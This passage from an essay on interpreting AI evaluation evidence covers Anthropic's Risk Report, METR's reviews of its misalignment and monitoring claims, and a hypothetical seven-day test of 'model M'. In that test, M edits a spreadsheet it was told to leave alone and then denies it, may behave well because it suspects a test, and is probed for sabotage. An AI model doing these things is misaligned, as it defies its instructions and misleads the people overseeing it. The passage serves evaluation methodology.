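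Each side also overstates its case in places. Readers can still examine saved outputs after a model retires, so Michaelov and colleagues go too far when they write that research on it "expires". Dong and colleagues likewise overstate when they conclude that a claim whose experiments cannot be reproduced is "beyond re-examination", since their own checklist accepts the release of raw outputs as a plan for a model's retirement. Open weights do not guarantee a sound result either. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the test questions in training, or that the questions may not measure what the researchers intended.

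### Release decisions

A researcher can wait for better evidence before publishing, but a company or regulator has to decide whether a model should be released, and delay has drawbacks too. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Release decisions therefore have to rest partly on judgement.

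Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how such a judgement is built from separate claims. It argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was unlikely as of July. Its numbered claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

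METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

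A reader can consistently accept the conclusion and reject much of the evidence. In this threat model, a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and capable of causing one. If there were only a 1% chance that the models were capable enough, the risk could not exceed 1%, however poor the evidence about their goals. (The figure is invented, and METR gave no such calculation.) But this argument would not apply to a much more capable successor, even if Anthropic used the same safeguards and got the same test results.

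A second invented example shows why it matters whether a method could detect a higher risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment method gives a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also gives that verdict 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" verdict reduces her estimate only from 10% to about 9%. If it gives that verdict only 10% of the time when the risk is high, her estimate falls to about 1%. In the first case she may still believe the risk is low, but almost entirely for reasons she had before the assessment.

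For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact it but redacted nothing. For a second review, of the risk that AI speeds up AI research, METR had much better access and drew on extensive non-public data, but still did not reach a simple yes or no. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

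Waiting for more testing is worth much more if the evaluators have new tests to run. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious fault that the first week of testing missed, and that another four weeks of new tests would find such a fault half the time. Waiting then has a 1% chance of preventing the harm the fault would cause, so it is worthwhile if that harm would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. If the evaluators would only repeat the same prompts, they might find the fault only 5% of the time, and the harm would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad.

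How much to rely on the findings also depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone three days after launch, though a suspension cannot undo harm already done. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it should demand stronger evidence before publishing. A company may reasonably release a model after a short test if it expects little harm and can withdraw the model quickly, but it should then say that it accepted the uncertainty, not that the test showed the model was safe.

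### A seven-day evaluation, claim by claim

Suppose a team tested model M for seven days in March, and the provider retired it in October. The team used a dated snapshot, and its reference answers from the first and last days matched. The team ran 150 unrelated office tasks once each on M and on L, a model released a year earlier, using a scaffold built for L. M completed 90 tasks, including 36 that L did not, and L completed 66, including 12 that M did not. In two runs, M changed a spreadsheet it had been told to leave alone and then denied it.

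The team also ran M ten times on each of 40 prompts that gave it a chance to sabotage its work. Reviewers found no sabotage in the 400 transcripts. They caught eight of the ten invented cases of sabotage that the team had hidden among the transcripts. In 30% of the runs, M's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. The team saved all its records and published six claims.

| Claim | As a finding about M or its period | As a guide to current models |
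|---|---|---|
| M altered a protected spreadsheet and denied it | Strong | Limited: a reason to test for the same behaviour |
| M completes about 60% of such tasks | Moderate | Weak |
| M does not sabotage its work | Weak | Very weak |
| M is better than L at these tasks | Strong | Weak |
| Models improve at office work by 16 points a year | Very weak | Very weak |
| Language models can do most office work | Unsupported as worded | Better tested directly |

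For the spreadsheet finding, the transcripts show what M did, and the matching reference answers make it unlikely that the provider switched models during the week. Someone should still check that the instruction was clear and that no other program changed the file. The claim would be weaker if the team gave a rate, since two cases in 150 runs are compatible with rates from about 0.2% to 5%.

M's 60% score has a 95% interval of 52–68% for similar tasks. If six of the 60 failures were runs that hit the token limit, M might have completed up to 96 tasks, or 64%, with a higher limit. The team had little time for elicitation and used another model's scaffold, so it should present 60% as M's result in this setup, not as the most M could do.

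The team found no sabotage in 400 runs, ten on each of 40 prompts. If all the runs were independent and reviewers caught 80% of cases, the upper limit on the sabotage rate would be about 0.9%. If the ten runs on each prompt always gave the same result, it would be about 9%. The 80% is a rough estimate because it comes from eight catches out of ten. The larger problem is that M may have behaved well because it suspected a test, and nobody can now repeat the prompts in a more realistic setting. The team should have reported the numbers of runs and prompts with the finding, and given both limits.

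M leads L by 16 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 25, even with a scaffold built for L. The team saved the result of each task, so readers can check the lead under other scoring rules. The ranking would be less certain for office work that the 150 tasks did not cover.

The team calculated the yearly trend by dividing the difference between M and L by the one year between their releases. Two models cannot show whether progress was steady or whether either model was typical of its year. The team should withdraw this claim or add several more models.

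**Language models in general.** The results support only the conclusion that at least one model could complete more than half of these tasks in March. The team would need to test several models from different developers to generalize about language models, and use tasks that represent office work as a whole to support a claim about "most office work".

A firm considering the newer model N could still use the 60% score as a starting point. At a power of 0.2, the 90 successes in 150 runs count as 18 in 30. Thirty runs of N on the firm's own tasks would carry as much weight as the discounted study, and interpreting them would not require the firm to guess how similar N is to M.
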